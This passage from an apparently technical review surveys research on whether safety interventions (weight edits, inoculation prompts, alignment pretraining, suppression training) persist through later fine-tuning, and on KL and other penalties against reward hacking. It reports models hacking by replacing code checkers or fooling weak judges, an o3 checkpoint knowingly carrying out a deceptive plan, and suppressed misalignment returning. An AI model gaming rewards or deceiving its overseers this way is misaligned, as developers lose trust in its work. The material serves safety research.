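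Glass and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote two edits into the weights, one that shortened answers and one that weakened refusal. To shorten answers, they built a brevity direction in the usual way, from prompts with and without a request for a very brief answer. They then amplified it, choosing a strength for each layer that shortened answers while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Amplification only scales up what a model already produces along a direction, so this edit depends entirely on a meaning the model learned earlier.

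They trained copies of each edited model in two ways. The supervised runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The other runs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences scores the answers. The table shows the average answer length in tokens on 300 prompts that invite a long explanation but end by asking for a brief one:

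| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The preservation ratio for brevity, averaged across five models, was 0.73 after supervised training and 1.03 after RLHF. The supervised average does not describe any of the models well, because the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while Qwen kept 0.29 of it and SOLAR kept none. Qwen's ratio somewhat overstates the loss, because its answers were so short to begin with that an increase of 10 tokens wiped out most of the effect.

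For the refusal edit, the average ratio was 0.31 after supervised training and 0.98 after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. They estimate that 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, about 260 examples or one every four steps, whereas little in the data specifically encourages long answers. RLHF also worked against the refusal edit because the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, but this signal was much sparser.

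This pattern fits the prediction, but the experiment can't establish it. The supervised and RLHF runs used different data, and the supervised runs had a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many steps, so supervised training may simply have moved the weights further. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. They also didn't vary the number of refusals in the data.

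The two models that lost their brevity are harder to explain. They also kept the least of the refusal edit, with ratios of 0.15 for Qwen and −0.04 for SOLAR, compared with 0.38 to 0.56 for the Llama models, so the model evidently matters as well as the data. The same data may also oppose an edit in one model but not in another, since ordinary OpenOrca answers could push an unusually terse model towards longer answers. Checking this would require knowing how the same supervised training changes answer lengths in unedited models, which Glass and colleagues did not report.

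They did report this for RLHF, where unedited models' answers also shortened, to 95.9 tokens. The gap between edited and unedited models therefore shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, or 77% of the original effect, so the brevity edit was a little less durable than its ratio of 1.03 suggests.

### How behaviour returned around an intact edit

The obvious explanation for a fading edit is that training restores the original weights. Glass and colleagues measured this with a recovery ratio. If $s$ is the strength of the edited weights along the steering direction, then

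$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{edited}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{edited}}}$$

so $\rho$ is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if training has fully restored the original strength. The average was 0.004, or 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%. After supervised training, the models had recovered 69% of the behaviour that the refusal edit removed, but only about 1% of the original strength. A second measure, which compared the whole update with the exact reverse of the edit, found that training had undone at most 0.79% of it.

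Training had therefore bypassed the edit. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random ones, but these changes were almost at right angles to the pattern that would have cancelled the edit.

Fine-tuning changes weights very little, which makes the low recovery ratio less surprising. The average update along the steering direction was only 1.2% of the original strength in that direction, so most of the edit would have remained even if the whole update had gone towards reversing it. The result does show that small changes elsewhere can restore a behaviour, so a developer who finds the edit still in the weights can't conclude that it still works.

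Glass and colleagues did not determine whether the models recovered the behaviour by reusing existing mechanisms or by forming new ones. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they did not test this. The finding resembles that of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who penalised features that cause misalignment and found that the misalignment came back by another route.

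Permanent edits and preventative steering both depend on what a direction means, but they face different risks. A permanent edit has to keep working as the model continues to change. Preventative steering ends when the developer removes the vector, and after that, the only risk is that the model picks up the trait from new data.

### Safety training and harmless data

Safety training teaches a habit, such as refusing dangerous requests, without relying on a prompt or a vector, and later training can weaken that habit. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that even benign data can have this effect. This seems to contradict the prediction, since benign data contain no harmful requests. But they may still weaken refusal indirectly. If every training example answers the user's question, fine-tuning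 reinforces complying but never refusing.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They described aligned models as elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning undermines alignment far more than what pretraining taught, possibly by orders of magnitude, and that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If they are right, later training should weaken alignment almost regardless of the data.

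The training method also affects how much a model changes. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The methods were plain supervised fine-tuning, DPO, inoculation prompting, conditional fine-tuning (which marks examples with a control token), KL-regularized training and ORPO, which adds a term to the supervised loss that favours good answers over bad ones. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on school maths problems.

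A questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy measured the models' persona drift, which became clear only at 400,000 tokens or more. Plain fine-tuning increased these traits the most, followed closely by inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL-regularized training produced no significant drift at any token budget. ORPO's stability may partly reflect slower learning, since at 800,000 tokens its model solved 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

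Training on correct maths solutions does not obviously reward psychopathy, so this drift is better evidence than the loss of refusal that a model's character can change without data that opposes it. However, the change was narrow, as scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable. The token budgets were also tiny, at less than a thousandth of the tokens in one MiMo step. But each update used only two examples, so the largest budget still allowed about 2,000 updates if an example has 200 tokens.

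The inoculation result is weak evidence about whether an inoculation prompt wears out. Vennemeyer and colleagues added requests for bad behaviour, such as reward hacking or logical fallacies, to half the training prompts. They held the data fixed across methods, so the answers were apparently still correct solutions, with no bad behaviour for the requests to explain. The requests also have little to do with the traits on the questionnaire.

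They also tested how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, succeeded. They report that KL-regularized training slowed the growth of this vulnerability, but their table of average success rates does not show this. On the maths data, KL-regularized training had the highest rate of the six methods, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for plain fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, its rate was between 0.3 and 0.9 points below that of plain fine-tuning, well within the margin of error. The table averages over five jailbreaks and all budgets, so an advantage at the largest budgets might not be visible. But the methods reportedly started with similar rates, so it is hard to see how a method with slow growth could have the highest average. The evidence for KL-regularized training is therefore stronger for persona drift than for jailbreaks.

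### Lessons taught before post-training

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before post-training by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to its pretraining or midtraining data. This teaches the model a meaning, whereas inoculation relies on one the model already has. The question of whether that meaning lasts is much the same for both methods.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text. Some also received synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced a tempting but harmful option and either rejected or chose it. All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they picked the misaligned option in multiple-choice scenarios, when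 the prompt told them that they were an AI:

| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Aligned AI, final stage only | 1% | 14% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Misaligned AI, final stage only | 74% | 48% |

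When the model was trained on aligned documents throughout, about 79% of the gap between it and the ordinary model survived post-training. The share was 53% when the documents appeared only in midtraining and 60% when they appeared in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Without a system prompt, the shares fell to about 60%, 27% and 45%. Late documents had the strongest immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

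They then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' misalignment mostly stayed at its post-training level. This counts against the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, at least for this kind of data, and supports the prediction that unrelated training doesn't change an intervention's effects.

Pretraining on aligned documents did not protect models against later fine-tuning on opposing data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, whichever documents they had been pretrained on. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, however, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in two models pretrained on alignment data and in one ordinary model. The pretraining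 documents evidently had not changed the meanings the prompt relied on.

The multiple-choice scenarios closely resembled the synthetic documents, which may have made the lessons look more durable than they were. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used about 340 million tokens of the same documents in an experiment on three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on documents about aligned AI systems, another on documents about misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

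On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. In ordinary chat, the two sets of documents produced similar scores on most tests, but the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on one test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI interprets this mainly as a failure to generalise, because the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. Scores on most chat tests also improved during reinforcement learning, and this improvement was larger than any effect of the documents.

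A smaller experiment suggests that values can fade even under unrelated training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. But the paper also lists gains that survive conventional fine-tuning among its contributions, so it is unclear how general the loss was. The documents also contained only about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smallest amount Tice and colleagues used.

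Of these cases, the invented token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is the closest to a meaning-based intervention. It still worked as an inoculation after training on 258 million tokens of chat that never mentioned it, so a meaning learned late can survive a fair amount of training that doesn't use it.

### When 2% of the data is enough

Glass and colleagues did not vary how much of their data opposed an edit, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this for midtraining in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models chose one of five ships for a trading voyage. Before this task, they trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

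When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time. But the rate fell to 13% when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The equivalent change reduced the other model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. The first model retained its knowledge of the charter's clauses and its stated preference for following rules over making a profit, so a developer who only asked about its values would have seen almost no difference.

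The 2% figure understates how strongly training pushed the model toward the profit motive. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so they gave no evidence about which to follow. If training works like Bayesian updating, only the 164 conflicting examples matter. Even if each raised the odds of the profit motive by just 5%, together they would multiply the odds by $1.05^{164} \approx 3{,}000$. This exaggerates the effect because the examples are not independent. Similar reasoning could still explain how 260 refusals among 262,144 OpenOrca examples restored so much refusal, since presumably few of the other examples involved harmful requests.

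Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of reading about the charter, even without conflicting examples. In a separate test on Gemma-4-26B, this reading raised charter-following by 34% after supervised training on the ambiguous task, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same task with the model answering directly. Following the charter and seeking profit had earned equal reward, but picking the most profitable ship may have been easier to learn than checking seven clauses.

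In runs where the model reasoned before answering, 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced the charter's influence only slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning, then chose the profitable ship anyway. It had kept the charter's meaning but did not act on it, much like the late o3 checkpoint that called its own plan deception and still carried it out.

### Do suppressed behaviours come back?

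A developer who finds a bad habit in a model can train it away, but later training may bring it back. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) studied this by first teaching models a bad habit. One version of GPT-OSS-20B learned to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions, and did so 70.3% of the time. Another became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

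They then suppressed each habit in several ways, including GRPO and supervised training on good answers. They also developed PEARL, a variant of GRPO in which some answers start partway through a stored bad answer, so that the model learns to recover from a bad start. Finally, they trained the repaired models on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to hints or insecure code.

The habit of following wrong hints came back a little. The rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% after supervised suppression, from 6.3% to 12.7% after GRPO, and from 1.7% to 3.8% after PEARL. This is at most weak evidence that the repairs fade when later training doesn't oppose them. The test had only 200 questions, and the rate counts only those the model answered correctly without a hint, so the first increase amounts to about six questions. None of the repaired models returned to the 26.1% rate at which GPT-OSS-20B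 followed wrong hints before it was taught the habit. Broad misalignment barely changed under further reasoning training.

Training on more insecure code was a much harder test. After supervised suppression, 3.6% of answers were misaligned, and this rose to 9.6% after 500 insecure examples and 17.4% after 6,000. With GRPO, the rate stayed below 1% after 6,000 examples and reached only 3.2% after 18,000, while with PEARL it remained close to zero throughout. All these models faced the same opposing data, so how a developer removes a habit can matter as much as the training that follows. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised suppression of hint-following held up better than PEARL when He and colleagues retrained the models on larger amounts of bad data.

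Suppression starts with a model that has already learned the behaviour, so later training may bring it back. Inoculation is meant to prevent the model from learning the behaviour, which should leave little to bring back. But if inoculation has only tied the trait to the training prompt, the model is closer to a suppressed one, and the same risk applies.

Reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour may also limit the damage from harmful data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on a mixture in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. On a 0-to-1 scale, its score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a model that had not yet had this reinforcement learning. But its score on a test of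 general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The model still learned the behaviour in the harmful data, but the damage spread less to other topics.

The rewarded traits may not be the cause. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. To find out, they would have to take a model that had received equally long reinforcement learning without rewards for those traits and fine-tune it on the same bad medical advice.

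## Does anchoring to the starting model preserve the effect?

If a prompt or steering direction loses its effect because the model drifts, limiting the drift might preserve the effect. Reinforcement learning usually does this with a KL penalty, which penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a fixed reference model. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that KL-regularized training prevented persona drift in small supervised runs. But the penalty restrains some kinds of change much more than others, and it no longer limits total drift over a long run if the developer keeps updating the reference.

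### How much change the penalty allows

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective. For each prompt $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training writes. The solution is the formula that Bhalla and colleagues used to explain inoculation:

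$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve it for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other model does better.

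Suppose a hack starts with a probability of 0.1% and earns 1 more unit of reward than any other answer. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies its odds by $e \approx 2.7$, so its probability rises to about 0.27%. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, so its probability rises to about 96%.

The formula doesn't include the number of training steps, so with a fixed reference, a run that converges ends at the same hacking rate after 10,000 steps as after 1,000. This could help inoculation. If an instruction makes the model hack 20% of the time at the start, training at $\beta = 1$ raises that rate to about 40%. Under Wichers and colleagues' theory, the neutral rate would then rise by about 20 points, compared with 80 if training pushed hacking to 100%.

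However, researchers often use much smaller weights. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward advantage of 1 can multiply the odds of hacking by about 485 million. A penalty this weak puts no practical limit on how much the model eventually hacks, although it can slow the increase.

### Moving the anchor

In long runs, developers sometimes reset the reference to the current model. If each stage reaches its optimum before the next begins, the factors multiply, and after $n$ stages the model is

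$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ten stages at $\beta = 1$ therefore end in the same place as one stage at $\beta = 0.1$. For the hack in the example, the probabilities are:

| Stages completed at β = 1 | Fixed reference | Reference reset after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 95.7% |

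Resetting the reference also changes which behavior the penalty preserves. After five stages, the reference hacks 12.9% of the time, so the penalty discourages the model from hacking less than that.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived this equivalence but found that resets work better in practice than a weaker penalty. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. No single value of $\beta$ matched the result with resets, and neither did lowering $\beta$ in stages. Their explanation is that the stages between resets give the model time to settle in a "flat" region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward and the reward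 model tends to be more accurate. Resets may therefore reduce some kinds of reward hacking even though they remove the bound on drift.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability. So the 21 extra days of reinforcement learning that Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 did not include the penalty.

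### What the penalty leaves free

In practice, training software estimates the penalty from the text that the model writes. Each token adds

$$\beta \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability under the model in training and $q_t$ its probability under the reference model. Because the text comes from the model in training, the penalty is lopsided. If a behaviour rises from 0.01% to 5% of answers, the KL term is about 0.26. If a behaviour falls from 5% to 0.01%, it is only about 0.05, because the model rarely writes the answers it has abandoned. The standard penalty is therefore better at discouraging new behaviour than at preserving old behaviour, such as the response to an unusual persona prompt.

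The penalty also applies only to training prompts, and in an inoculated run all of these include the inoculation instruction. If the reference model hacks when asked, the penalty discourages the trained model from ignoring the request, which should help preserve the instruction's effect. But no term in the objective compares the two models on neutral prompts, where the developer wants hacking to stay rare. The penalty can limit hacking there only indirectly, by restraining the updates.

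The penalty also does not keep a concept's internal encoding the same. Two models can give the same output probabilities on the training prompts but represent malice along different directions, so a frozen steering vector could stop working without any increase in the penalty. The projection penalties used to protect refusal act directly on activations, but cover only the directions the developer chose.

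Even on the training prompts, the penalty preserves the starting model's flaws. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that two answers with equal reward keep their original odds relative to each other at the optimum. Suppose a model starts with 30% correct solutions, 10% hacks that earn the same reward and 60% failures. At the optimum, correct solutions outnumber hacks three to one for any value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the failures disappear and the mix approaches 75% correct solutions and 25% hacks.

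Li and colleagues tested anchoring on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned single-digit multiplication. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training without the anchoring penalty made these errors rarer, because the shared weights also learned from all the problems where the same answer was rejected. Raising the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

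The result was different when the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. At one learning rate, training without a KL penalty raised the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by 60 percentage points, so staying close to the starting model would have been better. A KL penalty helps when the starting model's mix of rewarded answers is better than the mix that training without the penalty would produce. The experiment is far from a real language model, but the same condition should matter for inoculation, since we shouldn't expect anchoring to a model that already hacks to remove the hacking.

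Other measures of distance from the starting model can be stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, under its definition of reward hacking, a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. This penalty applies to changes in how often the model reaches each combination of situation and action. In several reward-hacking environments, it worked better than the usual penalty on changes in the model's choice of actions.

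In the single-answer example, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty makes the optimal probabilities rise linearly with reward instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 0.1$, the hack that started at 0.1% would reach only 0.6%, compared with 96% under KL, although the same $\beta$ does not make the two penalties equally strong. But a rare, correct solution would be just as hard to reinforce.

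### Mixed results against reward hacking

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using these judges' scores as the reward. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models learned to score well with their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this, but adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

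Ackermann and colleagues had more success on school maths problems, where a weak judge scored the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without a KL penalty, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% during training, as the model learned to fool the judge with brackets and invented tags. With a KL penalty of 0.05, it rose to 55.5%.

The difference may come from how the two studies scaled rewards. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. Relative to the reward, this changes the penalty's weight from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma_r$. If nearly all answers score close to the maximum and $\sigma_r$ falls to 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.05 acts like one of 0.005. The anchor could therefore weaken late in a run even though $\beta$ stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, but neither study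 tested whether that explains the difference.

The UK AI Security Institute's results also count against relying on the penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, and that the models' written reasoning matched their actions less well. The researchers note that it is not public whether frontier labs use such a penalty.

*Gradient regularization* gives up the anchor and tries to keep training in regions where the reward is accurate. If $J$ is the average reward, Ackermann and colleagues maximise

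$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient with respect to the weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The extra term favours flat regions. In the run with the weak judge, it raised true accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. It also did better when a fixed rule checked the answers. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 56.2% with gradient regularization, 52.1% with no penalty and 44.2% with a KL penalty.

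These gains do not show that gradient regularization preserves the meaning of prompts. The method does not limit how far a model can move from its starting point, and its theory rests on assumptions that language models do not strictly satisfy. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat region can still reward the wrong behaviour. The method might help an inoculated run by making the flawed reward harder to exploit, but it does not directly train the model to keep interpreting the instruction in the same way.

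### A penalty on the prompt only

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) describes a penalty that comes closer to protecting meaning. It restricts changes in how the model processes the prompt but not changes in its answers.

A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position, including positions inside the prompt. Developers usually ignore these predictions because the next prompt token is already known. *Prompt KL regularization* compares them with the reference model's predictions. In outline, the loss is

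$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prompt up to token $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Nothing in the extra term depends on the answer.

The penalty can still affect the answer, because the activations that predict the next prompt token also supply information for later tokens. Suppose a coding prompt mentions a test file, which the model initially treats as a check on its work. Reinforcement learning might teach it to treat the file as something to edit. If this change also alters the model's predictions for the words after the file's name, the penalty rises and pushes training toward the original interpretation.

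The method kept hacking rates below 3% on three tasks of different sizes, while standard training produced rates of up to 100%. It matched or improved true accuracy without changing the reward or the environment. An ordinary KL penalty restrains every new behaviour, including better solutions. This method does not constrain the answers, which could explain why it did not lose accuracy.

Two further experiments examined whether the model's processing of the prompt matters. In the first, steering at prompt tokens gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than steering at answer tokens. In the second, swapping prompt activations between models could both transfer hacking and reduce it.

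The swap separates the effect of processing the prompt from the effect of writing the answer. A hacking model and an honest model process the same prompt, and the hacking model then writes an answer using the honest model's prompt activations. Its own weights still produce every token of the answer, so if it stops hacking, the hacking must have depended partly on how it had processed the prompt. If the honest model starts hacking when it receives the hacking model's prompt activations, those activations carry enough information to cause the behaviour.

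This result is some of the best support for the overwriting view, because it suggests that reinforcement learning changes how a model interprets its task and that the change contributes to hacking. But the change occurs where training rewards it, so the result also fits the view that meanings persist unless training pushes against them. And a different representation of a coding task does not imply that the model has lost the meaning of "test" or "cheat".

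A developer using inoculation could apply the same penalty to training prompts that include the instruction. This would discourage changes in how the model interprets the instruction but still let it improve its answers. It would not stop the trait from leaking to neutral prompts, and combining inoculation with the penalty appears to be untested.

Training could also change the answer without raising the penalty. An activation at a prompt token affects the prediction of the next prompt token and, through attention, the answer. Training could change the part that affects the answer while leaving the prediction the same. A longer run would allow more time for such a change to occur, much as misalignment returned by another route when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer against a fixed set of features.

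A hacking rate below 3% doesn't mean that the method limits hacking permanently. The answers have no KL penalty, so hacks still earn full reward, and an optimum that always hacks may still exist. The method may work by making that optimum hard to reach. To test whether the protection lasts, researchers would have to continue training well past the point where unprotected models begin to hack. They would also have to give the model some hacks to learn from, in case it had failed to discover any.

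### Anchoring a prompt that the run does not use

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model under one prompt while placing the anchor on the default prompt, which has no system message. They theorise that a model's default persona influences its behaviour in every context. On this account, training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes what the two personas share, so the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the prompt evokes a more distant persona, the behaviour tends to stay confined to that prompt.

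They trained 120 models on four behaviours, using 15 system prompts, and measured how much more each model showed the behaviour under its training prompt than under others. This gap tended to be larger when the training prompt's activations were further from the default at the start of training. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the switch account, since a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" might confine a trait to that prompt partly because its activations are far from the default.

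Earlier, unrelated training can make a trait taught under a persona prompt spread more to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model under the default prompt to mention goblins, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The goblin training had moved the activations for those prompts closer to the default. The average gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

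Instructions kept much of their usual effect even after training that opposed them. After fine-tuning to accept harmful requests, Qwen3-4B accepted all of them by default, but a system prompt telling it to refuse cut acceptance to 26.2%. The original model accepted none, so the training weakened the default habit of refusing far more than the response to an explicit instruction.

To limit the spread of a new behaviour, Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty under the default prompt $s_\emptyset$ to training under the task prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$:

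$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{tr}}) + w\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\bigr)$$

They tested this on the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where a model can replace the function that checks its code. The table averages their results over four test prompts, one of which forbids hacking:

| Training method | Hacking | Problems solved |
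|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | Below 0.1% | 44.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also most of the learning. The penalty under the default prompt kept the gain in accuracy, though the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. Inoculation did poorly on both hacking and accuracy.

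Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, which should be too weak to rule out hacking in the long run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method makes hacks so rare that reinforcement learning has few to reinforce. If so, the protection could fail in a longer run, or in an environment where the hack is easier to find.

In supervised training, where every answer demonstrates the behaviour, the method largely confined hacking to the training prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the method cut Qwen3-4B's hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. Under the training prompt itself, the model still hacked 74.2% of the time, so the prompt had in effect become a trigger for hacking. This may be acceptable if the training prompt never appears in use, but "You are a helpful assistant" is among the most common system prompts.

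Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that the way a model processes its prompt affects whether a trained behaviour spreads. At one layer, they replaced a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, both of which come before the answer. When a behaviour stayed with its training prompt, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed more of it. When the behaviour spread, replacing those at the opening tokens had more effect. A penalty limited to the words of the system prompt might therefore miss the changes that make a behaviour spread.

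### Other remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in cost, and some remain proposals:

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on answers | A reference model must process every answer | Mixed, and it can reduce learning |
| Gradient regularization | A second gradient calculation per update | Better than KL in one set of experiments, but untested on prompt meaning |
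| KL penalty on the prompt only | A reference model must process every prompt | Strong results on three hacking tasks |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | Extra answers to generate during reinforcement learning | Strong results in one hacking environment |
| Replay of the model's own answers | Answers generated once, before training | Similar to KL in supervised runs |
| General instruction-following data | More training data | Proposed only for preserving inoculation |
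| Varied inoculation prompts | Almost none | Often weakens protection |
| Drift budget for key prompts | Repeated measurement during training | Proposed only for this purpose |
| Reward penalty for hacks | A reliable detector | Reduces hacking and keeps task performance |

Gradient regularization adds little to training time, because generating answers takes most of that time. In one setup, Ackermann and colleagues needed 7.4 seconds to generate a batch of answers. The update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularization and 0.06 seconds without, so the total rose by about 1%. The default-prompt penalty could slow reinforcement learning considerably, because the current model has to generate extra answers for it.

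In replay, the developer records the original model's answers under the default prompt before training, then mixes them into the training data. Of the methods tested, this is the closest to the data mixing that Wichers and colleagues proposed. In the supervised runs of Zhao and colleagues, replay cut Qwen3-4B's hacking under other prompts to 9.2%, slightly below the 10.7% with a KL penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, hacking fell from 87.1% to 25.0% with replay and 24.5% with the KL penalty. Replaying ordinary answers protects the model's default behaviour but not its response to an inoculation prompt. To protect that response, a developer could also replay answers to varied instructions, including the inoculation instruction on tasks outside the main training set, but this is untested.

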